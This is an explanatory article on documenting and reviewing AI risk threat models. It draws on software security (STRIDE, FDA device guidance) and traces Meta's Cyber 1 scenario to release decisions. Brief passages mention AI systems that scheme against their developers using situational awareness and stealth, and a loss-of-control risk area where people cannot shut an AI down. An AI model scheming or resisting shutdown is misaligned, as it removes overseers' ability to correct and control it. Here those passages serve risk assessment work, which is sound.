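# Documenting and reviewing the threat models behind AI risk assessments

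## What a threat model is and who needs to read it

A threat model describes how a harm could come about: who causes it, by what steps, what an AI system contributes, which defences stand in the way and how it ends. Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers of the most capable models use threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and what to do if a test finds one.

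Some authors prefer the term "risk model". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist group. The adversary can also be an AI system that knowingly works against its developer's intentions, as in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Company documents use "threat model" for both cases. A harm scenario is one concrete story within a threat model, specific enough to test or dispute.

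### Risk areas, thresholds and test results

People use the term "threat model" loosely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies by a research non-profit, has a table of "covered threat models" in which the full entry for OpenAI is "Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, AI Self-improvement". Those are risk areas. They show where the company is looking, but they aren't claims that an expert might be able to refute, such as "An untrained fraudster could use this model to rob a small company".

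A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be released. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A threshold should follow from a threat model. Google DeepMind says it first analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Someone who sees only the threshold can't tell whether it is set at the right level.

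A test result is even further from a statement of risk. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that a higher score doesn't translate directly into more damage because harm also depends on what attackers choose to do and how vulnerable their targets are.

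### The chain from scenario to decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how these pieces should connect. A developer picks a broad risk area and works with specialists to build detailed scenarios within it. The scenarios shape the tests, which show whether the model has abilities that the developer named in advance, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and release. The full chain runs from the harm scenario to the abilities it requires, then to test tasks, a threshold, safeguards and a decision. Traceability means that a reader can follow this chain from any test or decision back to a scenario, and from any scenario forward to a decision.

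An invented example shows how the chain works, though the harm is far milder than those that worry developers. A fraudster with no technical training wants to steal from a company of thirty people. He has to write a message that convinces the bookkeeper it came from a real supplier, get her to type her password into a fake login page, and use it to change the supplier's bank details before the next payment. The company's main defence is a rule that someone phones the supplier before new bank details take effect.

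Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split a misuse risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Suppose (all the figures are made up) that without AI there are 1,000 such fraudsters making 10 attempts a year each. The three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, each given that the step before it worked, so 5% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $20,000. Expected damage per year is then:

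1,000 × 10 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $10 million

Now give the fraudsters an AI model. It writes better messages, which lifts the first step from 0.5 to 0.7 and overall success to 7%. It also saves time, so each fraudster makes 20 attempts, and the easier work attracts another 500 people:

1,500 × 20 × 0.07 × $20,000 = $42 million

The table follows this scenario along the chain.

| Link | In the fraud example | What a reader cannot check if it is missing |
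|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | An untrained fraudster diverts a supplier payment | Whether the tests concern a harm that could plausibly happen |
| Abilities required | Imitating a supplier's writing; coaching a beginner through each step | Whether the tests cover the hard steps or only the easy ones |
| Test tasks | Beginners attack a mock company, half of them with the model's help | Whether the score measures the ability that the scenario needs |
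| Threshold | Beginners with the model succeed 1.5 times as often as those without | Why the bar is there, and whether it moved after the results came in |
| Safeguards | The model refuses to impersonate suppliers; monitors flag bulk requests | Whether the safeguards block the step that matters |
| Decision | A named manager approves release with those safeguards | Whether the evidence could have changed the outcome |

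This chain has a flaw that is visible only because every link is written down. The test measures only the success rate of attempts, but most of the added harm comes from the increase in their number. The success rate rises from 5% to 7%, a factor of 1.4, so the model stays below the threshold of 1.5. But 50% more people make attempts, and each person makes twice as many, so the number of attempts triples and damage more than quadruples.

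Real models can have the same structure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage. All four factors contributed, and no single factor mattered most across the set. The team warns against basing decisions on its exact figures, which seems right because its experts' estimates of quantities varied widely.

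The test in the example would also need about 2,200 beginners in each group to tell a 5% success rate from a 7% one (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of trial a threat simulation and lists two less demanding alternatives. A bottleneck assessment tests only the ability that experts believe is holding attackers back. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. Both are reasonable shortcuts, but they depend more on the written threat model. If the experts picked the wrong bottleneck or the company misjudged the older model, a reassuring result means little, and a reader can find this out only if the company has recorded the reasoning.

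Even when every link is written down, inferring real harm from test results remains unreliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem because real tasks have vague goals, complex and interactive settings are hard to reproduce in tests, and few evaluations involve representative numbers of people.

People disagree about whether threat models should include numbers at all. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times more damage can be checked against the record. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates companies' safety practices. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran were warier of elaborate models, because fine detail based on thin data can give a false sense of accuracy. According to both papers, though, building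 the model is useful even before anyone quantifies it. The fraud example supports this to some extent, because the mismatch between the test and the harm would remain even if the $20,000 figure were far off.

### What a usable record contains

There is no agreed standard for what a written threat model should contain. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. To check the chain, a reader needs at least the following.

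- **The actor and their resources.** "A criminal" is too vague to estimate anything from. Murray and colleagues use a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The fraudster is an OC1.
- **The steps, in order.** Each should be small enough for an expert to estimate. Splitting too finely backfires, because experts then imagine different attacks and their combined answers may describe none of them.
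- **What the AI adds over existing tools.** This is uplift, and it depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A company that compares its model with whatever is already on the market can let risk climb a little at each release, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".
- **The defences assumed.** In the example everything hangs on the phone call. If enough companies skip it to raise the last step from 0.25 to 0.5, both damage totals double.
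- **Evidence for each claim.** Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the rationales, and he objected to all three. That is one reviewer in one field, but it suggests that an expert can catch bad estimates when each one comes with its reasons.
- **Uncertainty.** The same team asks experts for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The record should also say how the steps depend on each other. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent.
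- **Scenarios left out, and why.** Combining the team's lists of actors, targets and attack types gives 560 possibilities, of which it models a handful, chosen partly for historical precedent and plausibility. Such a selection can understate the total risk, which is awkward when a company wants to show that a model is safe enough to release.
- **Author and date.** Readers need somebody to question, and they need to know which models and attacks the author had seen.
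- **What would prompt a revision.** Participants in the workshop generally favoured events over fixed calendar dates alone. Plausible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a fresh test result or the failure of a core assumption.

### Where the chain appears in company documents

Companies spread this material over three kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy on how the company identifies, tests for and responds to severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks if they had not already, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests and their results. In a risk report, a company uses threat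 models and evidence to argue for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose.

Companies therefore tend to publish thresholds in the framework and scores in the system card, often months apart. The reasoning that connects them may be in a risk report, if the company writes one, or in no public document. In December 2025, METR surveyed twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in only nine.

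### Four kinds of reader

Internal challengers are staff who criticise a threat model they did not write, before anyone approves it. They can in principle see everything, including drafts, raw results and details too dangerous to publish. But they share an employer and a launch date with the people they are criticising. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and the staff who build it.

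External reviewers often see unpublished material, though the company usually decides how much. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers work out their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. The reviewers did this with a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The company's threat model rested on the theory that severe harm requires an AI with both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth. Because Google DeepMind had stated this theory, the reviewers could test it, and they concluded that mundane unreliability could also cause severe harm without any scheming.

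Governments may have a legal mandate or security clearances that entitle them to details a company keeps from everyone else. Their actual access depends on the law and on voluntary agreements.

The public, including journalists and most researchers, gets the published documents with the company's redactions. SaferAI's ratings suggest that few companies publish their scenarios. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed attack plan helps attackers, but companies can still disclose part of a threat model. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues supported tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail, and suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact values. In the fraud example, a company could tell everyone that its estimate depends on the phone call to the supplier, but show the message that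 fooled the bookkeeper only to reviewers.

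## Threat modelling and design review in software security

Software engineers were writing threat models well before AI developers borrowed the practice. Adam Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* dates the company's documented methods to 1999. In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed every Microsoft employee to announce a security initiative called Trustworthy Computing. A University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter on threat modelling lists the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) among the initiative's early results. The SDL covers requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Threat modelling belongs to the design stage, because a flaw costs much less to fix on a diagram than in a finished product. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* asks designers to stop thinking about how a product should work and consider how somebody might abuse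 it.

### The steps, on a small login service

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists five steps: define the security requirements, draw a diagram of the application, identify threats, mitigate them, and check that the mitigations work. For example, a shop that wants customers to log in to its website might require that only the account holder can get into an account, and that account holders can get in whenever they like.

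The team draws a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, here the customer. Processes are running programs, here the login program. Data stores hold information, here the account database. Data flows are the arrows between these elements, and this service has four. The customer sends a password to the login program, which returns a session token (a string that the browser sends with each later request to prove that the customer has logged in). The login program also sends a query to the database, which returns a record.

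The team then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different amounts of trust. One runs between the customer's browser and the shop's servers, because anyone on the internet can send anything across it. Another surrounds the database, because most of the shop's staff have no reason to read it. The team also writes down its assumptions, such as "the connection to the browser is encrypted". If that assumption is false, several threats that the team dismissed become possible.

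The team looks for threats by going through the diagram with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) sets out which kinds apply to which elements. An external entity is open to spoofing and repudiation, a process to all six kinds, and data stores and data flows to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The login service therefore has 2 + 6 + 3 + 12 = 23 combinations of element and threat to consider. The table gives one threat for each letter of STRIDE.

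| Letter | Threat to the login service | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing**: posing as another user or program | An attacker tries thousands of passwords on one account | Ask for a code from the customer's phone as well | Enter the right password with no code and expect a refusal |
| **Tampering**: changing data or software without permission | An employee overwrites a customer's stored password | Let only the login program write to the database | Try to edit a record from a staff account |
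| **Repudiation**: denying an action, when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer claims never to have logged in before a disputed purchase | Keep a log of logins that staff cannot edit | Log in, then try to delete the entry |
| **Information disclosure**: obtaining private information | The error message "no such user" reveals who has an account | Give one message for wrong names and wrong passwords | Compare the replies to real and invented names |
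| **Denial of service**: making the system unavailable to its users | An attacker floods the login program with requests | Cap the requests from each source | Flood it from one machine and log in from another |
| **Elevation of privilege**: gaining powers reserved for others | A customer edits a session token to pose as an administrator | Sign each token and reject altered ones | Edit a token, send it back and expect a refusal |

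Mitigations can create new threats. For example, locking an account after five wrong attempts is an obvious defence against password guessing, but it lets anyone who knows a customer's username lock that customer out by typing five wrong passwords. The original design didn't allow this denial of service. So the team has to go through the threat list again after choosing its mitigations.

A bigger weakness is that STRIDE only generates threats to things on the diagram. This diagram leaves out the "forgot your password?" page. If that page emails a reset link to whatever address the visitor types in, an attacker can bypass every control in the table. The person who drew the diagram is less likely than others to notice the gap, which is a good reason for someone else to review it. Microsoft now pairs threat modelling with a security design review of the threat model. *The Trustworthy Computing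 Security Development Lifecycle*, an early account of the SDL, reports that the company preferred to put its security team inside the development organisation, because the team had to be available for frequent discussions during design and product groups had to trust it with sensitive technical and business information.

Teams also have to update the threat model as the software changes, and Microsoft requires them to do this throughout the product's life. If the shop later lets people log in with a Google account, the diagram gains an external entity and at least two data flows, and the list of threats becomes out of date.

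### When a regulator asks for the document

In a software company, colleagues read the threat model. A medical-device manufacturer in the United States must also satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a product off the market. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026 edition) describes the security file the agency wants to see before a device goes on sale.

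Most of the FDA's guidance is advice: "should" means a recommendation, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding part is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023, which covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale and a list of every software component. They must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and must supply patches. The law doesn't name a threat model among these duties. The FDA recommends one as part of the evidence, so a manufacturer that leaves it out has to support its claim of security with other evidence.

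According to the FDA, the threat model should cover the whole system around a medical device, including hospital networks and update servers. It should identify risks and mitigations, and inform an assessment of the risk before and after each mitigation. It should also cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal, which a traditional safety assessment might overlook. Manufacturers can choose their own method but should explain the choice and state their assumptions. As an example, the FDA says that hospital networks are hostile, so the manufacturer should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages.

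The diagrams include at least four "views". One shows the whole system and its connections. Another covers attacks that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a network when there aren't enough nurses to watch all the patients. A third follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device. The rest cover individual functions, such as delivering treatment or sounding an alarm, wherever a security failure could affect patients. Riskier devices need more documentation, so a thermometer with no network connection needs far less than one that controls other equipment.

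The file should also make the threat model traceable to the risk assessment, the component list and the tests. For every view, the FDA suggests "precise links" between parts of the diagram, the associated hazards and controls, and the testing. Suppose that nurses log in to an infusion pump over the hospital network to set a dose (the example is invented). The trace might run as follows:

1. **Assumption.** An attacker on the network can record messages and send them again.
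2. **Threat.** The attacker records a genuine "raise the dose" command and replays it an hour later, when the patient no longer needs it.
3. **Control.** Each command carries a number that the pump accepts only once.
4. **Test.** A tester records a command, resends it and confirms that the pump refuses.
5. **Remaining risk.** The attacker can still block a command to lower the dose, so the pump needs an alarm for lost connections, with its own test.

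A reviewer can start at any line and check the next against it. If the manufacturer had assumed the network was safe, the second line would be missing, and the reviewer could trace the omission to that assumption.

The FDA also asks for details of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. These include who the testers were, their skills, their independence from the developers, and the test's scope, length and methods. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report. It should also explain why it left any finding unfixed or postponed the fix, and say when any postponed fix will arrive and which devices will get it.

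A product's security documentation can change the FDA's decision about it. In one example the FDA gives, software for a nursing station's alarms lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. The agency may ask for more data, and if the response is inadequate, it would probably refuse to treat the product as equivalent to one already on sale, which would close a common route to market.

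### Evidence on whether the practice works

STRIDE is an established threat modelling technique, but there is little evidence of how well it works. In 2013 Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft had never published a figure on its effectiveness. They ran what they described as the first study to measure it, with 57 final-year master's students in computer science at KU Leuven in Belgium.

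In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publishing system from about 50 pages of documentation. They first had three lectures, more training than most Microsoft practitioners had received. Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

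On average, a team worked about 25 hours and spent half of that time writing up the threats. It found 21 real threats, reported 5 that were wrong and missed 39. Averaged across teams, 19% of reported threats were wrong and 64% of real threats were missed. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including writing time. In the third year, 16 students analysed a larger version of the system that already had some security controls. They did slightly worse, with 24% of their reported threats wrong and 69% of the real ones missed.

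The participants were students working on one system, and professionals may do better. The count of missed threats could also make the method look better than it is, because the experts counted only threats in the catalogue. Neither they nor the students would have noticed threats outside it, such as a new kind of attack. On the other hand, the missed threats may not all have been important, since the study didn't weigh threats by the damage they could do.

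The teams seemed unaware of how much they had missed, rating the steps as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats. Results also varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. In the two categories with the most missed threats, the experts saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, which suggests that a second team would catch many of the first one's omissions. If two teams each missed 64% of the threats and their gaps were unrelated, only about 41% (0.64 × 0.64) would be missed by both. The real gain would be smaller because teams with the same training will share some blind spots, but this still supports having reviewers draw up their own list of threats before they read the author's.

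The third-year students also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system would have some kind of login. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. There were four teams and no comparison group, so some of this improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem.

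Which threats people find depends on the method they use. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it until the end. Participants who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and wrote detailed attack scenarios. The others finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. Both groups were about equally productive at finding high-priority threats. Starting with risk looks much more useful for harms as severe as those that AI developers worry about.

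None of this shows that threat modelling prevents attacks. The best evidence on whether it does comes from *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018), a study with New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city government's computers. The researchers trained 25 of its staff, 37% of the workforce, in Center of Gravity, a method from nineteenth-century military strategy. Unlike STRIDE, it starts with each person identifying the one asset on which their work depends. They then ask what that asset needs and how those needs could fail, and plan defences.

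After a one-hour class, each participant had an individual session and took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. The plans contained 147 mitigations in total. Participants reported that a third of these were new and nearly another third improved on existing defences. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats listed in them, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a fake submission to check that the leaders were paying attention, and both leaders rejected it.

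A month later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the defences that came out of the exercise blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led the agency to fix three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers. The agency had put these defences in places it couldn't previously monitor, so it is fairly safe to credit them with the results.

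It is less clear that threat modelling produced these results, because the study had no control group, the participants were volunteers and their own leaders judged the plans. An hour of structured thinking about security, in any format, might have worked as well. The figures also do not show how many of the 541 intrusion attempts would have caused damage. Still, Stevens and colleagues could count real attempts that the new defences stopped, which is rarely possible in this field.

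### How much of this carries over to AI

All of these methods depend on a known design. The FDA wants engineers and reviewers to be able to follow data, code and commands from any part of the system to any other. Inside a large language model, people can do this only in fragments. Engineers choose the model's architecture, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and no component on a diagram corresponds to a capability such as writing malware. The system around the model, however, is ordinary software, with user accounts, filters, logs and servers that hold the model's weights. STRIDE works as well for the theft of those weights as for the theft of a password database.

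AI misuse also differs from the shop's case in who needs protecting. The shop's threat model covers its own system, but when a criminal misuses an AI model, the victim is usually someone other than the developer, and many of the defences are outside the developer's system. In the supplier fraud described in the previous section, the outcome depended on a phone call made by a company with no connection to the AI developer, and no data flow diagram of the developer's product would have included that call.

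Attacks on software are frequent enough to study. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and the FDA tells manufacturers to design products without them. AI developers can learn about fraud and hacking in a similar way, because both are common and leave traces in account records. They can't do so for AI-assisted biological attacks with mass casualties, because there would be records to study only after such attacks had happened.

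Software security offers limited support for numerical risk estimates. The FDA holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, because some failures are deliberate. This position is hard to reconcile with the quantitative models that Murray and colleagues built for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The FDA instead asks about exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. If a penetration tester exploits a weakness, the agency assumes that attackers will find it easier to exploit as the device ages. A capability test is an AI developer's nearest equivalent to a penetration test, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A tester who breaks into a pump has demonstrated the attack on the real product, whereas a model that answers difficult virology questions has shown only one part of what an attack requires, and the threat model has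 to supply the rest of the argument.

Third, software can be patched. The FDA asks manufacturers to track what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took and how long it took to reach devices in use. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can also act fast, by adding a filter, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. But it can't delete one dangerous ability with a code change and prove with a single test that the ability is gone, because the same request in different words may bring it back. If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

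Medical devices pose a similar problem, since some stay in use after the manufacturer stops supporting them. For risks that may grow after sale, the FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst case beforehand and build in matching controls, or justify a milder assumption for the device's whole life. The same rule seems sensible for an AI model whose weights are about to become public.

Record-keeping practices such as versioning transfer more easily, because they don't depend on how the product works. The FDA expects manufacturers to update the threat model when new threats or vulnerabilities appear, including after release, and to separately assess each version still in use. An AI developer that offers several models with different safeguards needs to do the same, because otherwise a reader can't tell which AI model a threat model describes.

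The practice of naming owners is just as easy to copy. The FDA wants a manufacturer's plan for handling vulnerabilities to identify the personnel responsible, and the manufacturer's test reports to state who did the testing. An AI threat model would similarly name a person responsible for each assumption, who must revisit it when the evidence changes. These practices don't come with a ready-made template, since STRIDE prescribes no format for the written record and the FDA accepts several.

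The strongest case is for having someone other than the author review a threat model. The KU Leuven teams had a documented design and a checklist, but they missed most of the system's threats and didn't realise it. An AI developer has a less complete picture of its product and no comparable catalogue of threats, so its first draft probably leaves out more. Microsoft's solution was a security team close enough to the product groups to see sensitive details. The FDA puts more weight on independence, and notes that some tests may need a third party to be independent enough. AI companies face the same trade-off between access and independence when choosing reviewers, because the people who know enough to find the gaps often work alongside the people who wrote the threat model.

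## How Meta's framework traces a harm scenario to a release decision

Few companies publish their harm scenarios. Meta (2025) published its scenarios in its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated 3 February 2025, nine months after it signed the Seoul commitments. It replaced the framework in April 2026 and has since published test results for models it assessed under the new version. A reader can therefore follow one scenario, the automated break-in of a well-defended corporate network, from its first wording to the release of a model.

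### The structure of the 2025 framework

Meta began with six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. Each had to meet four criteria. Meta had to be able to identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of it. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. And it had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

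For each outcome Meta wrote one or more "threat scenarios", its name for harm scenarios, and gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" that a model would need to carry them out. Testing has two stages. Meta first checks whether the model has the enabling capabilities at all. If it doesn't, Meta concludes that the scenario is out of reach and carries on training. If it does, Meta runs further tests to see whether the model could carry out the scenario itself. The results place the model at one of three risk levels:

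- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta can release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift but can't enable a whole scenario. Meta doesn't release it unless mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Development stops.

A leadership team then approves the release, or asks for more tests or more mitigations.

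Each scenario covers only one essential part of the path to catastrophe. A model must be able to do that part to bring about the catastrophe, but even then it may face other barriers. So when a model appears to reach Critical, Meta pauses development and runs a new threat modelling exercise to look for those barriers. If it finds one, it adds a scenario to the framework and the model can drop to High. The logic is sound, but Meta would be revising its threat model just after a model had appeared to reach Critical, when its staff had the most to gain from finding another barrier. Outsiders could judge such a revision only if Meta published the old scenario, the test result and the case for the new barrier together.

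Meta starts from outcomes partly because capabilities change quickly, while the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same. The same capability can be either useful or harmful, so Meta thinks a threshold based on capability alone would exaggerate the risk and hold back valuable models. Meta also expects a short list of outcomes to keep attention on the most urgent dangers.

Google DeepMind sets its threshold at the minimal set of capabilities needed for a path to harm, whereas in Meta's framework enabling capabilities only trigger more tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that capability thresholds like Google DeepMind's are easier to measure than thresholds stated as an amount of risk, and that they track risk better than computing power does. Readers of Meta's framework can see the harm scenario and dispute it, but they get no clear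 threshold that a test could show a model has crossed.

### Following Cyber 1 forwards

Meta labels the corporate break-in "Cyber 1". In this scenario, an AI system gets into the network, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine ("lateral movement") and steals data or holds it to ransom. Meta's example of an enabling capability is skill at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

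| Link | What Meta published in 2025 | What it left to judgement | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice security | Why such a break-in is catastrophic | An estimate of the victims and the damage |
| Threat scenario | The AI runs the whole attack, for much less than black-market services cost and/or in a short time | Who the attacker is, and what counts as cheap or quick | An actor, a price and a time limit |
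| Enabling capability | Reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level | Which other abilities the attack requires | The full list, with a reason for each item |
| Assessment | Tests of the capability, then of the scenario | What score is good enough | The tasks and a pass mark set in advance |
| Risk level | Critical if the attack wouldn't happen without this model, High for "significant uplift" | How much uplift is significant | Results for attackers with and without the model |
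| Decision | A leadership team reviews the remaining risk | How the team weighs risks against benefits | The decision-maker's name and reasons |

The gaps in this chain are of different kinds, and they need different repairs.

Cyber 1 does not specify an attacker. Meta says its scenarios distinguish between high- and low-skill actors, and the biological ones do, but none of the three cyber scenarios includes an actor. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies specify the actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Cyber 1 gives the techniques and little else. This matters because an experienced ransomware gang needs far less help from a model than an amateur does. Meta deliberately withheld the detailed steps and the full list of capabilities while it worked out how to balance transparency and security, but that hardly justifies leaving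 out the attacker's skill level. Meta could fill this gap by publishing a sentence about the attacker or by showing the details to a reviewer.

Meta asserts some of the links between a harm scenario and a release decision without arguing for them. It defines a catastrophic outcome as devastating harm to humanity, then gives ransoming a company as an example of what the attack might achieve. Perhaps the idea is that a model that can do this once can do it to thousands of companies, but Meta doesn't make that case. The choice of capture-the-flag challenges has a similar problem. Meta itself points out in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, that these puzzles usually involve a single weakness and don't require chaining steps together, as real attacks do. Disclosing these links isn't enough to fix them, because someone still has to supply the missing arguments.

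Nobody can reliably measure either of the thresholds in Meta's framework, "uniquely enable" and "significant uplift". By "uniquely enable", Meta means that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. To test that, Meta would have to know what every attacker could do with every other model and tool. If two companies released equally capable models in the same week, each could say that attackers could have used the other's. "Significant uplift" is measurable in principle, but Meta said that evaluation science was too weak to give definitive numbers and left the final decision to senior staff. To fix this, Meta would have to choose a different threshold, because more openness wouldn't make either of these measurable.

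*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the cyber threshold is very high and the commitments are very high-level. The objection to the threshold seems right, because Cyber 1 requires full automation against a fully patched network, and many real companies are behind on their patches. A model could do a lot of damage to them before it came close to achieving Meta's scenario.

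### What survived the 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced the document with version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version keeps all six outcomes in revised wording, though Cyber 1 changed a good deal. It also adds a third area, loss of control, for cases in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
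| Target | A corporate network with best-practice security | Any environment with the security typical of its class |
| Harm | The compromise itself | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| The AI's role | Automates the whole attack | "Substantially contributes" to it |
| Comparison | Black-market prices | The cost and time of an attack without frontier AI |
| Response at High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
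| Response at Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Who approves | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Much of this is an improvement. The outcome now includes a harm, although there is no figure for "significant" financial loss. Because the target is weaker and the AI's role is looser, the scenario now covers models that help human attackers, which largely addresses the complaint that the bar was too high. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two routes to Critical.

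Meta has also improved the baseline, though it hasn't applied the change throughout. An outcome now counts as net new if people couldn't cause it without general-purpose AI, so Meta can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. But the glossary still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", which could still allow risk creep.

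The new responses at High and Critical are less of a retreat than their labels suggest, because the 2025 version already let Meta release a High model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. But the default has shifted from stopping to proceeding with conditions, and much more now depends on the evidence that mitigations work.

Meta promises to justify each modification in a change log. The log for version 2 lists changes but gives no reasons for them. It also doesn't mention that Meta rewrote Cyber 1 and replaced a biological scenario about carrying out complex laboratory protocols with one about increasing the impact of otherwise low-impact attacks. Readers can find these changes only by comparing the two documents.

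Version 2 does include some numerical criteria. If a model scores at least 75% on any category of simple capture-the-flag challenges, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. The score is a "pass@10", the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For Cyber 1, Meta's example of a High result is a model that completes at least one realistic attack across several machines without setting off any alarms, again measured by pass@10.

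Meta says the new framework defines "threat models, evaluation protocols, and deployment thresholds", which is roughly true of Cyber 1. For Cyber 3, which covers large-scale fraud, Meta explains how it will choose tests and thresholds but doesn't set any. Meta didn't publish numerical thresholds until its first Muse Spark safety report on 28 April, three weeks after the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed them before it saw the scores.

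### Tracing a test back to its scenario

A reader can also start from a result and work backwards. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, consists of ten simulated network attacks in which the model has to find a way in, move between machines and reach an objective on its own. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) states that this benchmark stands in for Cyber 1, so the first step back, from the benchmark to Cyber 1, is easy.

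Showing that the test fits the scenario is harder. The original Muse Spark completed none of the ten attacks, and in April Meta rated its cyber risk as moderate. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports that rating, finding that the model lacked the autonomous ability to carry out Meta's scenarios. But autonomy was the 2025 standard. The 2026 wording requires only that a model contribute substantially, and a model that never finishes an attack alone might do that by helping a skilled criminal finish one.

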